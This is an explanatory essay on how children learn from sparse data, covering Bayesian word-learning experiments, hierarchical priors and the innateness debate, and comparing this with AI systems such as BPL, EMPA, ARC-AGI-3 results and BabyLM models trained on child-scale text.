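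Children learn much of what they know from other people. *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (Xu and Tenenbaum, 2007) describes several experiments that show how. At 18 months, a child who hears "Look, a fep!" follows the speaker's eyes and takes the word to mean what the speaker is looking at, even if the child was looking at something else. In another experiment, an adult announced "Let's glip the doll", did one thing and said "Oops!", then did another and said "There!" Children took "glip" to mean the second action. In a third, an adult asked for "the chromium tray, not the blue one". After hearing "chromium" once or twice, many children correctly took it to mean the olive green of the other tray, and about half remembered it some five weeks later. They needed very little data, but the adult had chosen wording that made the meaning clear. Text on the internet also contains many explanations,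 but they weren't written for one particular reader at the moment of confusion.

### Bayes' rule and the three Dalmatians

Tenenbaum, Kemp and colleagues (2011), in *How to Grow a Mind*, try to explain in one framework how the mind gets so much from so little. Their answer is that if a learner's conclusions go beyond the data, something else must supply the difference, namely the learner's prior. Bayes' rule gives the correct way to combine the two:

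P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) ÷ Σ P(d | h′) × P(h′)

Here h is a hypothesis and d is the data. P(h) is the prior, how probable the hypothesis was before the data. P(d | h) is the likelihood, how probable the data would be if the hypothesis were true. P(h | d) is the posterior, how probable the hypothesis is given the data. The denominator adds up the product of likelihood and prior for every hypothesis h′ under consideration, so that the posteriors sum to 1. If John coughs, a cold is a better explanation than heartburn, which doesn't cause coughing (low likelihood), or lung disease, which is rare (low prior).

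Xu and Tenenbaum apply the rule to a child who sees a Dalmatian and hears someone call it a "fep". The word might mean Dalmatian, dog or animal. If the child then sees two more Dalmatians called feps, all three meanings still fit, so a learner who only rules out wrong meanings learns nothing new. Yet "Dalmatian" now seems more likely, because if "fep" meant dog, it would be a suspicious coincidence that all three examples were Dalmatians.

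The calculation assumes that the examples are a random sample of the things the word refers to. If the category has K members, each example has a probability of 1/K, and n examples in a row have a probability of (1/K)^n. Perfors (2014) compares this to drawing balls from a bag. A red ball is more likely to come from a bag with one red ball and one green than from a bag with one red and four green, and each further red ball (with the earlier ones put back) makes the smaller bag more likely.

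Suppose the categories have relative sizes of 1, 2 and 4, roughly the ratio Xu and Tenenbaum used to choose their test objects. Suppose also that the learner starts out thinking "dog" is three times as likely as either of the others, because people usually call a dog a dog.

| | Dalmatian | Dog | Animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative size | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Prior | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Relative likelihood of one Dalmatian | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
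| Prior × likelihood | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Posterior after one Dalmatian | 36% | 55% | 9% |
| Relative likelihood of three Dalmatians | 1 | 1/8 | 1/64 |
| Prior × likelihood | 0.20 | 0.075 | 0.003 |
| Posterior after three Dalmatians | 72% | 27% | 1% |

After one Dalmatian, the learner's best guess is that "fep" means "dog", and after three it is "Dalmatian". To decide whether a poodle is a fep, the learner adds up the posterior probabilities of all the meanings that include poodles. The total is 64 per cent after one Dalmatian and 28 per cent after three.

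Xu and Tenenbaum tested the prediction on 22 adults and two groups of 36 children aged three and a half to five. A puppet called Mr Frog, who spoke another language, wanted all the feps and nothing else. In the second experiment with children, the researchers used terriers instead of Dalmatians, and named a single object three times so that children heard the word equally often in both conditions. The percentages show how often people extended the word to other objects, averaged over animals, vegetables and vehicles.

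| Who, and what they saw | Same narrow kind (e.g. Dalmatians) | Same middle kind (e.g. other dogs) | Same broad kind (e.g. other animals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, one example | 96% | 76% | 9% |
| Adults, three of the same narrow kind | 95% | 16% | 1% |
| Children, one example named three times | 96% | 40% | 17% |
| Children, three of the same narrow kind | 94% | 6% | 0% |

Both adults and children narrowed the word's meaning sharply after three examples. A learner that only counted how often the word occurred with a terrier would have treated the children's two conditions alike.

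### Does the mind really follow Bayes' rule?

Spencer, Perone and colleagues proposed in 2011 that memory and visual comparison explain the effect. Three Dalmatians side by side draw attention to their spots, so people remember the spots and look for them in the test. As this account predicts, the effect disappeared when people saw the examples one at a time. In *Still Suspicious* (2018), Lewis and Frank ran 12 experiments with 50 adults each to find out why the results differed. The effect was large whether people saw the three examples together or one at a time, as long as the single examples came first. It disappeared or reversed slightly if people had already seen the sets of three. Lewis and Frank think those people still had the earlier Dalmatians in mind and so did not treat the single one as the only example.

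This preserves the effect in adults, but the results from children are less clear. Jenkins, Samuelson and colleagues (2014), in *Non-Bayesian noun generalization in 3- to 5-year-old children*, tested the model's prediction that children who know more about the categories should interpret the word more narrowly. The children who knew more interpreted it more broadly, and the model couldn't reproduce the pattern.

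The assumption about random sampling also implies that three Dalmatians should tell a learner little about a word's meaning if the speaker picked them without knowing what the word covers. In an earlier experiment, learners generalised much more narrowly when a knowledgeable teacher chose the examples. Lewis and Frank, in *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning*, repeated it in five experiments and found a smaller difference in the same direction.

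A more general worry is that a modeller can choose priors and category sizes to fit almost any result. If there were 50 dogs for every Dalmatian and category size were just the number of animals, three examples would favour "Dalmatian" over "dog" by a factor of 50^3, or 125,000, and nobody in the experiment seems to have been that sure. Xu and Tenenbaum instead estimated the sizes from people's judgments of how similar the objects were, which is reasonable but gives a much weaker preference for "Dalmatian". Tenenbaum and colleagues claim only that the mind approximates Bayesian inference, and only in tasks it is well designed for. People are notoriously bad at working out probability problems consciously.

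The children in these experiments were also at least three and a half and had spent years looking at animals and learning words. Like the video game experiment, these studies don't show how much data people needed to acquire their priors.

### Where do the priors come from?

In the fep example, the prior rules out most of the possible meanings. The 45 objects in Xu and Tenenbaum's experiments can form 2^45 possible sets, or about 35 trillion. If every set were equally likely to be the meaning of a word, the best guess would always be only the objects already named, and the learner would never apply the word to anything new. If words can only name the branches of a family tree that splits in two at each fork, 44 candidates remain.

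A learner can acquire such constraints from experience. Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, illustrate this with bags of marbles. You empty 20 bags and find that 10 contain only black marbles and 10 only white. If you then draw one black marble from a new bag, you would probably bet that the rest are black too, because you learned from the earlier bags that each bag has a single colour. Philosophers call such knowledge an overhypothesis, a belief about which hypotheses are worth considering.

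The model has several levels. At the bottom are the marbles, and above them the mix of colours in each bag. The next level describes the bags in general with two numbers: β, the average share of black marbles, and α, which is small if each bag tends to be all one colour and large if every bag has much the same mix. After one black marble from a new bag, the probability that the next is black is

(αβ + 1) ÷ (α + 1)

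With β at 0.5 and α at 0.1, this is 95 per cent. If earlier bags were all mixed and about a quarter black, so that β is 0.25 and α is, say, 10, it is only 32 per cent. The model infers α and β from the earlier bags, using Bayes' rule at each level.

Children seem to learn something similar about words. They come to expect that things with the same name have the same shape, whatever their colour or texture. Kemp and colleagues cite an experiment in which training gave children this "shape bias" earlier than usual, which is good evidence that they learn it. The preference for words like "dog" also seems to be at least partly learned, since in the results for single examples it was much weaker in children than in adults.

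A general rule can be learned faster than the details it covers, because every case is evidence about the rule. Tenenbaum and colleagues call this the "blessing of abstraction". They describe two programs that had to work out from patients' records which of 16 medical conditions caused which, with about 10^46 possible networks of causes. The program that couldn't learn general rules found the right network from 1,000 patients but made mistakes with 80. The program that could learn them discovered from only 20 patients that the conditions fell into two groups, diseases and symptoms, and that diseases cause symptoms. With 80 patients, it found nearly the whole network.

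But learning has to start from something. Kemp and colleagues fix the prior on α and β in advance, and suggest that theorists keep adding levels until the top one is simple enough to be plausibly innate. Tenenbaum and colleagues say that a program can learn even an abstract idea of causation, but that nobody knows whether children do. In *Making AI More Human* (2017), Gopnik raises the practical objection that someone has to do a lot of work beforehand to specify the right hypotheses, whereas children somehow come up with new ones. Her grandson, then five, proposed that an adult who wants to be a child again should stop eating vegetables, because vegetables make children grow into adults.

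### How much is innate?

Spelke thinks that evolution supplied the core systems. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus agrees that much is innate and wants AI researchers to build more of it in. In 2018 he listed ten candidates, including ways of representing objects, causes, places and paths, and the ability to tell an individual from its kind. LeCun, who debated him at New York University in 2017, wants to build in as little as possible. He thinks that babies learn how the world works mainly by watching it, and that a machine with a general learning method and some basic drives could do the same. Marcus replies that LeCun's best-known invention, the convolutional network, works well because it has a built-in assumption that an object looks the same wherever it appears in the picture.

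The best evidence for Spelke's side would be an ability that appears before an infant could have learned it. Three and a half months is not early enough to settle this, because an infant who is awake for eight or nine hours a day has by then had about 900 hours to watch objects. Studies of newborns give mixed results. Four-month-olds who have watched a rod slide back and forth behind a box seem to take the two visible ends for one object, since they later look longer at two short rods than at a whole one. Newborns look longer at the whole rod, as if they had seen two pieces. This difference fits learning, but it also fits an innate ability that matures after birth, as teeth do. A later study found that newborns also saw one rod if it moved in jerks, so they may have failed the first test because their eyesight was poor.

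Experimenters can control what young animals see much more strictly than what human infants see. Newly hatched chicks that have become attached to a partly hidden triangle later prefer a whole triangle to a broken one, even though they have seen almost nothing else. So a brain can perceive a partly hidden object as whole almost from the start, though human infants may acquire this ability differently.

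Evidence that an ability grows with the relevant experience, as the shape bias does, would support LeCun's side. Stronger support would come from a network that acquires an infant's expectations with little built in and no more data than an infant gets. If such networks kept failing on an infant's data while similar ones with a built-in concept of objects succeeded, that would favour Spelke and Marcus. Both tests are possible, and they would be more informative than further arguments about the age at which infants first look longer at unexpected events.

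To build a child machine, researchers would mainly have to discover the starting knowledge if Spelke and Marcus are right, or the learning method if LeCun is right. Lake and colleagues leave the matter open, arguing that abilities present early in life will help later learning whether they are innate or learned. In an October 2025 interview, Conversations with Tyler's *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology*, Gopnik goes further and rejects the contrast between nature and nurture as the wrong framework.

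### What Gopnik thinks children do that AI doesn't

Gopnik's essay in The Humanist Review, *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (2026), uses three stories about intelligence: a golem, a pot of stone soup and a digital child. The golem is a clay creature of legend that comes to life and gets out of control. She told the John Templeton Foundation that many people imagine AI this way, as a superintelligent agent that will take over the world, but that current systems are not like that. In the folk tale of stone soup, travellers promise to make soup from a stone and persuade the villagers to add the real ingredients. In Gopnik's version, the AI companies have the stone, and everyone who wrote the text, rated the answers or worded the questions has supplied the ingredients. She and three co-authors argued in *Science* in 2025 that large models are "cultural and social technologies" that, like writing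 and libraries, pass on what people have already found out.

Children learn by acting on the world. One of Gopnik's papers, now in press, reports that when children and adults choose what to try in working out causes, they are sensitive to how much control an action gives them and how varied its effects are. A child with a new toy will press the button that does different things when pressed in different ways, and will learn from this what causes what.

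The contrast was sharper when models only predicted text. An AI agent that writes a program, runs it and changes it when it fails also learns from the results of its own actions. But its developers usually choose the task and the measure of success, while the infants who banged the ball on the table chose their own experiment.

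## What happens when these abilities are programmed into machines?

If researchers know what gives children their head start, they can write it into a program and test whether the program learns as quickly. Several groups have tried this, and their programs learned a new handwritten character from one example and a new video game in a few hundred moves. That is about as fast as people and far faster than the neural networks of the time. But each program worked only in the narrow domain whose concepts its designers had supplied. By late 2026, a large language model without hand-written concepts was solving unfamiliar games in fewer moves than a typical person.

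### The missing ingredients

Lake and colleagues listed five things they thought neural networks lacked. Two are the start-up software, intuitive physics and intuitive psychology. The other three concern learning. Compositionality means building new ideas out of familiar parts, so someone who knows wheels, platforms and handlebars can make sense of an unfamiliar two-wheeled vehicle at first sight. Causality means the learner models how the data was produced, so it treats a letter as the result of pen movements and not just a pattern of dots. Learning to learn means using earlier tasks to learn later ones faster.

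The paper's example of what goes wrong without these abilities is Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. DQN, a reinforcement learning network from DeepMind, played it for 924 hours and then scored less than a tenth as much as a professional games player who had practised for about two. Improved versions reached 96 per cent of the professional's score, but also needed a great deal of play. Two of the paper's authors watched an expert play for two minutes on YouTube, then matched or beat the professional's score after at most 20 minutes of practice. People can also switch goals immediately, for example to getting the lowest possible score, while DQN would need retraining.

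### A character as a program

Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), which Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum published in 2015, represents a written character as a small program for drawing it. To invent a character, BPL

1. chooses how many strokes it has;
2. builds each stroke out of short pen movements from a library;
3. chooses how each stroke joins the others, for example at the end of an earlier stroke or partway along it;
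4. runs the resulting program with small random variations, as a person's handwriting varies, and turns the path of the pen into an image.

Every choice has a probability, which BPL estimates from recordings of people drawing characters in other alphabets. The probability of the whole sequence is

P(program) × P(pen path | program) × P(image | pen path)

To learn a new character, BPL works backwards from a single image to the programs that make this product large. A T, for example, is likely to be two straight strokes, one meeting the other at its middle, and unlikely to be five tiny strokes that happen to line up. BPL can then judge whether another image could have come from the same program, or run the program to draw more examples.

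The test uses Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets. The learner sees one character and has to find the same character among 20 from that alphabet, written by someone else, so guessing would be wrong 95 per cent of the time. *The Omniglot challenge* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019) compares the results after practice on 30 other alphabets with those after practice on only five.

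| Learner | Errors after 30 alphabets | Errors after 5 alphabets |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.5% at most | – |
| BPL | 3.3% | about 4% |
| Simple convolutional network (2015) | 13.5% | 23% |
| Prototypical network (2017), trained on many one-example tasks | 13.7% | 30% |
| The same, with extra characters made by rotating the originals | 6.0% | – |
| Attentive comparator (2017), with rotated and distorted characters | 1.5% | – |

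The column for five alphabets is more informative, since most people can read and write only one or a few. With five, BPL's error rate rose only slightly, while the prototypical network's more than doubled. BPL could also draw new examples of a character. Judges who tried to tell these from people's drawings were right 52 per cent of the time, and only 3 of the 48 judges did reliably better than chance.

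The comparison favours BPL in one respect, because BPL was trained on recordings of pen movements and the networks were trained only on finished images. Its designers also built in the knowledge that characters consist of strokes. People know this too, so BPL may be a fair model of an adult who can write, but somebody had to work out the structure of handwriting before the program could learn any. BPL also had no way of combining several examples of a character, as people do when they see several 7s and realise that the cross-bar is optional.

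*A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021) points out that later research mostly used an easier version of the Omniglot test, which mixes characters from different alphabets. AI companies don't usually report Omniglot scores for new models. *What Makes a Gavagai?* (2026) studies the related problem of learning a visual concept from one positive example and a few negative ones. The nearest test with current scores is ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must find the rule that turns one grid into the other. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4 per cent on it in July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. So networks can now find a visual rule from a few examples, though the score doesn't show how much practice on similar puzzles they need first.

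### A program that works out the rules of a game

*Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) describes EMPA, the Exploring, Modeling, Planning Agent, which has much more built in than strokes. It has a language for describing simple video games. A description lists the kinds of object and how each one moves, for example at random or by chasing something. It also gives the effects of contact, such as pushing, destroying or picking up, and the conditions for winning and losing, such as "the player wins when no blue objects are left". Objects affect each other only by touching, as in Spelke's account of what infants expect.

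A game with ten kinds of object has more than 3.6 × 10^37 possible descriptions. EMPA starts by treating them all as equally probable and uses Bayes' rule to find the ones that best explain what has happened so far. To get useful evidence, it plans to bring together kinds of object it hasn't yet seen touch, even if this takes many moves. It plans by simulating the game under its best current description. Many games give no reward until the end, so EMPA also assigns rewards for reaching subgoals and for moving towards them.

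Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games, in which every object was a plain coloured block. They measured

learning efficiency = (levels completed ÷ levels in the game) × (levels completed ÷ steps taken)

In the game Bait, the player pushes boxes into holes to clear a path to a key. EMPA completed all five levels in fewer than 1,000 steps, so its efficiency was at least 0.005. Double DQN, an improved version of DQN, took 250,000 steps to complete two levels, so its efficiency was 0.0000032, about 1,600 times lower. Across all the games, EMPA was within a factor of ten of people on 79 and beat them on about two-thirds. Double DQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22.

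Tsividis and colleagues do not present this as a fair comparison, since deep reinforcement learning is not designed to capture what people already know. EMPA was also given a list of objects and their positions, so it didn't have to learn to see. More importantly, the games' designers had used the same description language that EMPA used for its hypotheses, so the correct hypothesis was almost always among those it could consider. Tsividis and colleagues say it is an open question whether the approach would work when it isn't.

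Five years later, language models reached a similar standard without the special language. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which Tenenbaum co-wrote, tested eight openly available models on 12 games of this kind. The models read the colours and positions of the objects as text and reasoned in words before each move. People solved 75 per cent of the levels, the best language model 65 per cent, EMPA 64 per cent and Double DQN 28 per cent. Seven of the eight models also came closer than EMPA to the number of steps people took to win a level for the first time.

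The language models had some help from their instructions, which included a general description of such games and hints on discovering rules, and from their training text, which must have contained a good deal about video games. They were worse than people at using what they had learned. To win a level again, people typically took 32 steps and EMPA 34, while the language models took 45 to 88. Some of them repeated their first winning route, including its detours, even after describing a shorter one. The larger models did this less.

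### Practice in combining words

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks couldn't explain compositionality. Anyone who can understand "John saw Mary" can also understand "Mary saw John". A system that stores sentences as symbols in a structure gets this ability automatically, but a network could in principle learn one sentence without the other.

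Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, tried to teach a network the ability through practice alone. They invented small languages whose sentences stand for rows of coloured circles. For example, "wif" might mean green, "dax" red and "lug" blue. "Blicket" puts the colour after it between two copies of the colour before it, and "kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after. "Wif blicket dax kiki lug" then means blue, green, red, green. After studying 14 examples, people interpreted 80.7 per cent of new sentences correctly, and 72.5 per cent of those whose answers were longer than any they had studied.

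The network was an ordinary transformer, the type behind most language models, with only 1.4 million parameters. Lake and Baroni trained it on 100,000 episodes, each with a different invented language. In every episode, the network received some examples and a new sentence, and training adjusted its parameters to improve its answer. Memorising any single language would not have helped, so the network had to become good at learning a language from examples. Lake and Baroni then fixed its parameters and tested it on a new language. It was right 82.4 per cent of the time. It also made some of the same mistakes as people, because the training had included typical human errors.

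The network's ability was narrow. The same method failed every time on standard tests with longer outputs or new sentence structures. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) gave 100 new sentences to the most systematic version of the network, which Lake and Baroni had reported as perfect. It interpreted 51 of them correctly whichever words and colours were used, and always got 25 wrong. It could learn a word that meant "repeat" two to eight times, but not once or nine times, because every rule in its training had produced between two and eight circles. On one sentence it did far worse when the new colour was yellow than when it was green. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) reports similar failures.

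Goodale and Mascarenhas didn't test people on their new sentences, though anyone who had learned "repeat eight times" could almost certainly learn "repeat nine times". Lake and Baroni had warned that their network wouldn't cope with kinds of problem outside its training. They showed that a network can acquire a compositional skill without built-in symbols, but theirs needed 100,000 languages to do so. They don't suggest that children learn this way. The only general language model with a reported score on the task is GPT-4, released by OpenAI in 2023, which got 58 per cent.

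### Machines that choose what to practise

People set the tasks for BPL, EMPA and Lake and Baroni's network. Developmental robotics, a field that builds robots to acquire skills in stages as infants do, tries to let the machine set its own. The French researcher Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and his colleagues do this by rewarding a robot for learning progress:

reward = earlier prediction error − recent prediction error

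The robot gains little from what it can already predict or from what it can't learn to predict, so it practises things it can't yet predict but can learn to. In an experiment published in 2007, researchers put a robot dog on a baby's play mat with one toy to bite and another to swat. It began with random movements and later concentrated on biting the first toy and swatting the second, although nobody had rewarded it for either.

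A simpler kind of curiosity also works in video games. In 2017 Deepak Pathak and colleagues at Berkeley rewarded a program only when it predicted results badly. It learned to get through more than 30 per cent of the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* without any reward for progress. But a program with this reward can get stuck in front of a screen of random noise, which it can never predict. Oudeyer's formula avoids this problem because a program can't get better at predicting noise. EMPA avoids it by looking only for new kinds of contact, but it can do this only because its designers specified that contact matters.

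### Unfamiliar games in 2026

Tests with new games try to prevent a model from relying on what it already knows. The best known is ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit organisation, launched in March 2026. Its 135 small games come without instructions or a stated goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. For each level, the score is

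(human actions ÷ AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

where the human figure comes from the second-best of ten people playing for the first time. A model that takes ten times as many actions therefore scores 1 per cent. Thinking between moves costs nothing. People solved all the games, but none of the leading models tested at the launch reached 1 per cent.

| Date (2026) | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
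| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best at the launch | 0.37% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, keeping only its own notes | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, keeping its earlier reasoning | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra, keeping its earlier reasoning | 100% |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and the December figure from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. Some earlier failures came from forgetting. In one game described in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), no leading model had got past the first level under the official set-up, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six once it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next.

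It is less clear how unfamiliar the games still were. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public, and could have trained it on similar puzzles. The Decoder reports that on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor than it did on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than the older model on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. This looks more like the result of good priors about puzzle games than of a general improvement in learning.

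The gap between people and machines was wider in other tests. In *AI GameStore* (2026), which appeared in February and predates the models in the table, models made almost no progress in 30 to 40 per cent of 100 games and usually reached 10 to 30 per cent of the median human score in the rest. In August, *DiG-bench* (2026) introduced 70 games about discovering rules, each of which at least one person had beaten on a first attempt. Its results suggest that models have more trouble finding the rules than following them. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), from October, compares college students with agents, some of them built on Opus 5. The best student in each game still scored higher than the agents. After a poor round, the top three students beat their personal best in the next round 33 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for the agents. The students were more willing to try something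 different, while the agents tended to repeat a strategy that had worked.

### The bitter lesson

General models caught up with EMPA, which fits a pattern that Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, described in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". He argued that general methods that use more computation have eventually beaten methods that rely on built-in human knowledge, and by a large margin. Chess programs that searched deeply overtook those built on strong players' ideas, and statistical speech recognisers overtook those that relied on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Sutton says that building in knowledge helps at first, but progress then levels off while computation keeps getting cheaper. He wanted researchers to build in only methods such as search and learning, which can make use of any amount of computation.

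ARC-AGI-3 provides a small example of the problem. According to The Decoder, the older model Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a game for which people had written special supporting software, but zero on an unfamiliar game with the same software. EMPA's concepts are much more general than that software, but EMPA would fail just as badly in a game where objects act on each other at a distance.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days that people had not really left the knowledge out. Like Marcus, he pointed to the assumption that designers had built into convolutional networks, and said that people still put much ingenuity into designing networks and choosing training data. In a 2025 interview with Patel, Sutton made a similar point about language models, saying that they use massive computation but are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge. He expected systems that learn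 from their own experience to overtake language models.

Sutton's examples also come mostly from fields where data were plentiful or where a program could generate its own by playing against itself. Computation can't so easily make up for missing data, so BPL's results with five alphabets, which show that built-in structure helps when data are scarce, don't contradict him. He never denied that such structure helps in the short run. His argument is weakest for robots and other machines that have to collect data slowly in the real world.

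### Better learning or better priors?

Much of the success of BPL and EMPA came from priors that people supplied. BPL started with knowledge of strokes, and EMPA started with knowledge of objects, contact and goals. Each could learn quickly because its priors had already ruled out most wrong answers.

But priors don't explain everything, because a learner that knows what kinds of rule are possible still has to find the evidence. When Tsividis and colleagues replaced EMPA's exploration with mostly random moves and left its description language alone, EMPA failed badly on many games. *Language and Experience* (2025) found a similar difference among people. In a game that required players to test combinations of objects, a quarter of them tested systematically and learned about as efficiently as a model that chose moves for the information they would provide. Another 40 per cent solved fewer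 than two of the four levels. The two groups presumably had much the same ideas about objects and goals, so they differed mainly in how they used them.

The recent models suggest that training can supply both. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra wrote down the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of the game and plan its moves. This is close to what EMPA does, but no programmer gave GPT-6 Astra a language for describing games. Lake and colleagues may have been right that a fast learner needs to build models out of reusable parts. Tsividis and colleagues left open whether machines would acquire such abilities from experience or get them from people who had studied the mind. For simple games, experience now seems to be enough, though GPT-6 Astra had gone through a full pretraining run before it played them, so its experience was unlike a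 child's.

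## What can a neural network learn from one child's experience?

GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games quickly, but only after pretraining on more text than anyone could read. To find out how much a neural network can learn from a child's experience, researchers train networks on recordings of what children hear and see. These networks have learned to tell most English speech sounds apart, match some common nouns to pictures, judge depth and pick out objects. They have trouble with the rarer parts of grammar, and those trained on transcripts of talk at home have learned almost nothing about how the world works.

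### What a success or a failure would mean

Researchers can't remove what evolution gave a child, but they can choose what a network starts with. If a network with few built-in assumptions learns an ability from the input a child gets, then that input contains enough information, and a child doesn't need innate knowledge to acquire the ability. Children might still have that knowledge, because evolution can provide what they would otherwise learn later from experience. A failure is harder to interpret, because the child may have a better starting state or learning method, or the recording of the child's experience may have left something out.

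The best-known argument of this kind is about grammar. To turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. A child who had heard only simple questions might conclude that the first "is" always moves, and say "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Both rules fit nearly everything young children hear, yet children settle on the right one. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued in the 1960s that they must therefore have innate constraints on what a grammar can be, which he called universal grammar. Linguists call his argument the poverty of the stimulus.

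### Ten million words or a hundred million

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, tests how much grammar a language model can learn from a realistic amount of text. Entrants train on at most 10 million words in one track and 100 million in another. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs*, a review by Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (September 2026), compares the winners with other models trained on similar amounts of text.

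The main test is BLiMP, a set of 67,000 sentence pairs. One sentence in each pair is grammatical and the other breaks a rule, as in "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". The model earns a point if it assigns the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50 per cent. Individual people score close to 90 per cent.

| Year | Winning design | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | ELC-BERT | Each layer receives its own mixture of the outputs of all earlier layers |
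| 2024 | GPT-BERT | One network practises both predicting the next word and filling in missing words |
| 2025 | AMLM-Hard Decay (10 million words) and Simple Diffusion (100 million) | GPT-BERT, with more practice on the words it finds hard to predict |

The 2026 competition added a track in English, Dutch and Chinese. GPT-BERT still has the best BLiMP scores in the review, at 81 per cent with 10 million words and 86 per cent with 100 million. GPT-2, an older OpenAI design that only predicts the next word, reached 75 per cent with 100 million. Filling in gaps seems to help because the network can use the words on both sides. Children hear words in order, so the better models are less like children in this respect.

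Children hear more complex sentences as they get older, so entrants sorted the training text from easy to hard, by sentence length, variety of words or complexity of grammar. None of these curricula helped consistently. Having a program order the text using the model's own predictions made more difference, but children may not do anything similar. The 2025 winners, however, gave their model extra practice on difficult words, which resembles the way the infants learned more about a ball after it had surprised them.

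BabyLM has also had a track in which a small model learns by interacting with a larger one. A good result there would be weak evidence about how children learn, because the larger model has usually learned from far more text than any parent has.

Conversation with children doesn't seem to be especially good training text either. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words got the same BLiMP score whether the words came from recorded conversations with children or from Wikipedia. Only about a tenth of the 2024 winner's training text was speech addressed to children, and the 2025 winner of the smaller track used none. Bazin and colleagues conclude that the models and children must learn differently, since a good model of a child ought to benefit from a child's input. But any English text contains plenty of sentences like "dogs bark", so BLiMP may be a poor test of what conversation with children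 adds. The review itself mentions the Tsimane, a people of the Bolivian Amazon, whose children hear very little speech addressed to them.

The word limit is also less strict than it looks. The first two competitions let models go through their text any number of times, and the later ones allow ten. Ten passes through 100 million words expose a model to a billion words, nearly five times what a twenty-year-old from a talkative home has heard. The organisers defend this repetition by arguing that people can go back over what they remember.

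The models do worst on the constructions that matter most to Chomsky's argument. GPT-2 scored 65 per cent on a test of these after training on 10 million words. It was barely above chance at forming questions, and training on 50 million words didn't help. Other small networks, trained on conversations with children, also failed to learn the rule about the main clause. Bazin and colleagues therefore reject the claim by some psycholinguists and philosophers that language models have refuted Chomsky. They add that the results don't prove Chomsky right.

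That seems fair, but the case against the models is weaker than it may appear. GPT-BERT scores within a few points of individual people on ordinary grammar, but none of the studies in the review tested it on the rare constructions. They tested GPT-2 and similar networks, which are worse than GPT-BERT at ordinary grammar. A better learning method might close much of the remaining gap without any built-in grammar.

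### One family at a time

BabyLM's text comes from many homes, books and websites, and no child hears all of it. Feng and colleagues instead trained models on transcripts from individual families in BabyView, a collection of videos from cameras that young children wear on their heads at home. The transcripts from the 20 English-speaking families range from about 1,000 tokens to 726,000. Even the largest contains less speech than a child in a talkative home hears in a month.

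The models took four tests. A grammar test called Zorro works like BLiMP but uses only simple words. Another measures how well a model's sense of which words are similar agrees with people's, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 is perfect. In the third, the model has to infer that an unfamiliar kind of thing has the properties of the larger category it belongs to. The fourth tests everyday knowledge by asking which of two continuations is more plausible. These are the results for GPT-2 with 124 million parameters:

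| Training text | Tokens | Grammar | Word similarity | Inherited properties | Everyday knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the single families | 142,000 | 55% | 0.05 | 50% | 50% |
| Largest single family | 726,000 | 58% | 0.04 | 50% | 50% |
| All 20 families | 2.8 million | 67% | 0.15 | 51% | 50% |
| Guessing | – | 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |

As the training text grew, scores improved on grammar, improved a little on word meaning, and did not improve on everyday knowledge. Trained on all 20 families' text, GPT-BERT, the BabyLM winner, did no better than GPT-2, scoring 67 per cent on grammar and 50 per cent on everyday knowledge. Feng and colleagues suggest that talk at home contains too little about the wider world, and that children may need books and outings to learn the rest. People also rarely say what everyone in the room can see. A parent doesn't tell a toddler that a cup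 will fall if it goes over the edge of the table. The toddler learns this by pushing the cup, which a learner with only the transcript cannot do.

Models trained on similar amounts of text from different families differed by several points, so the amount of text isn't the only factor. The variety and structure of the language also seemed to matter.

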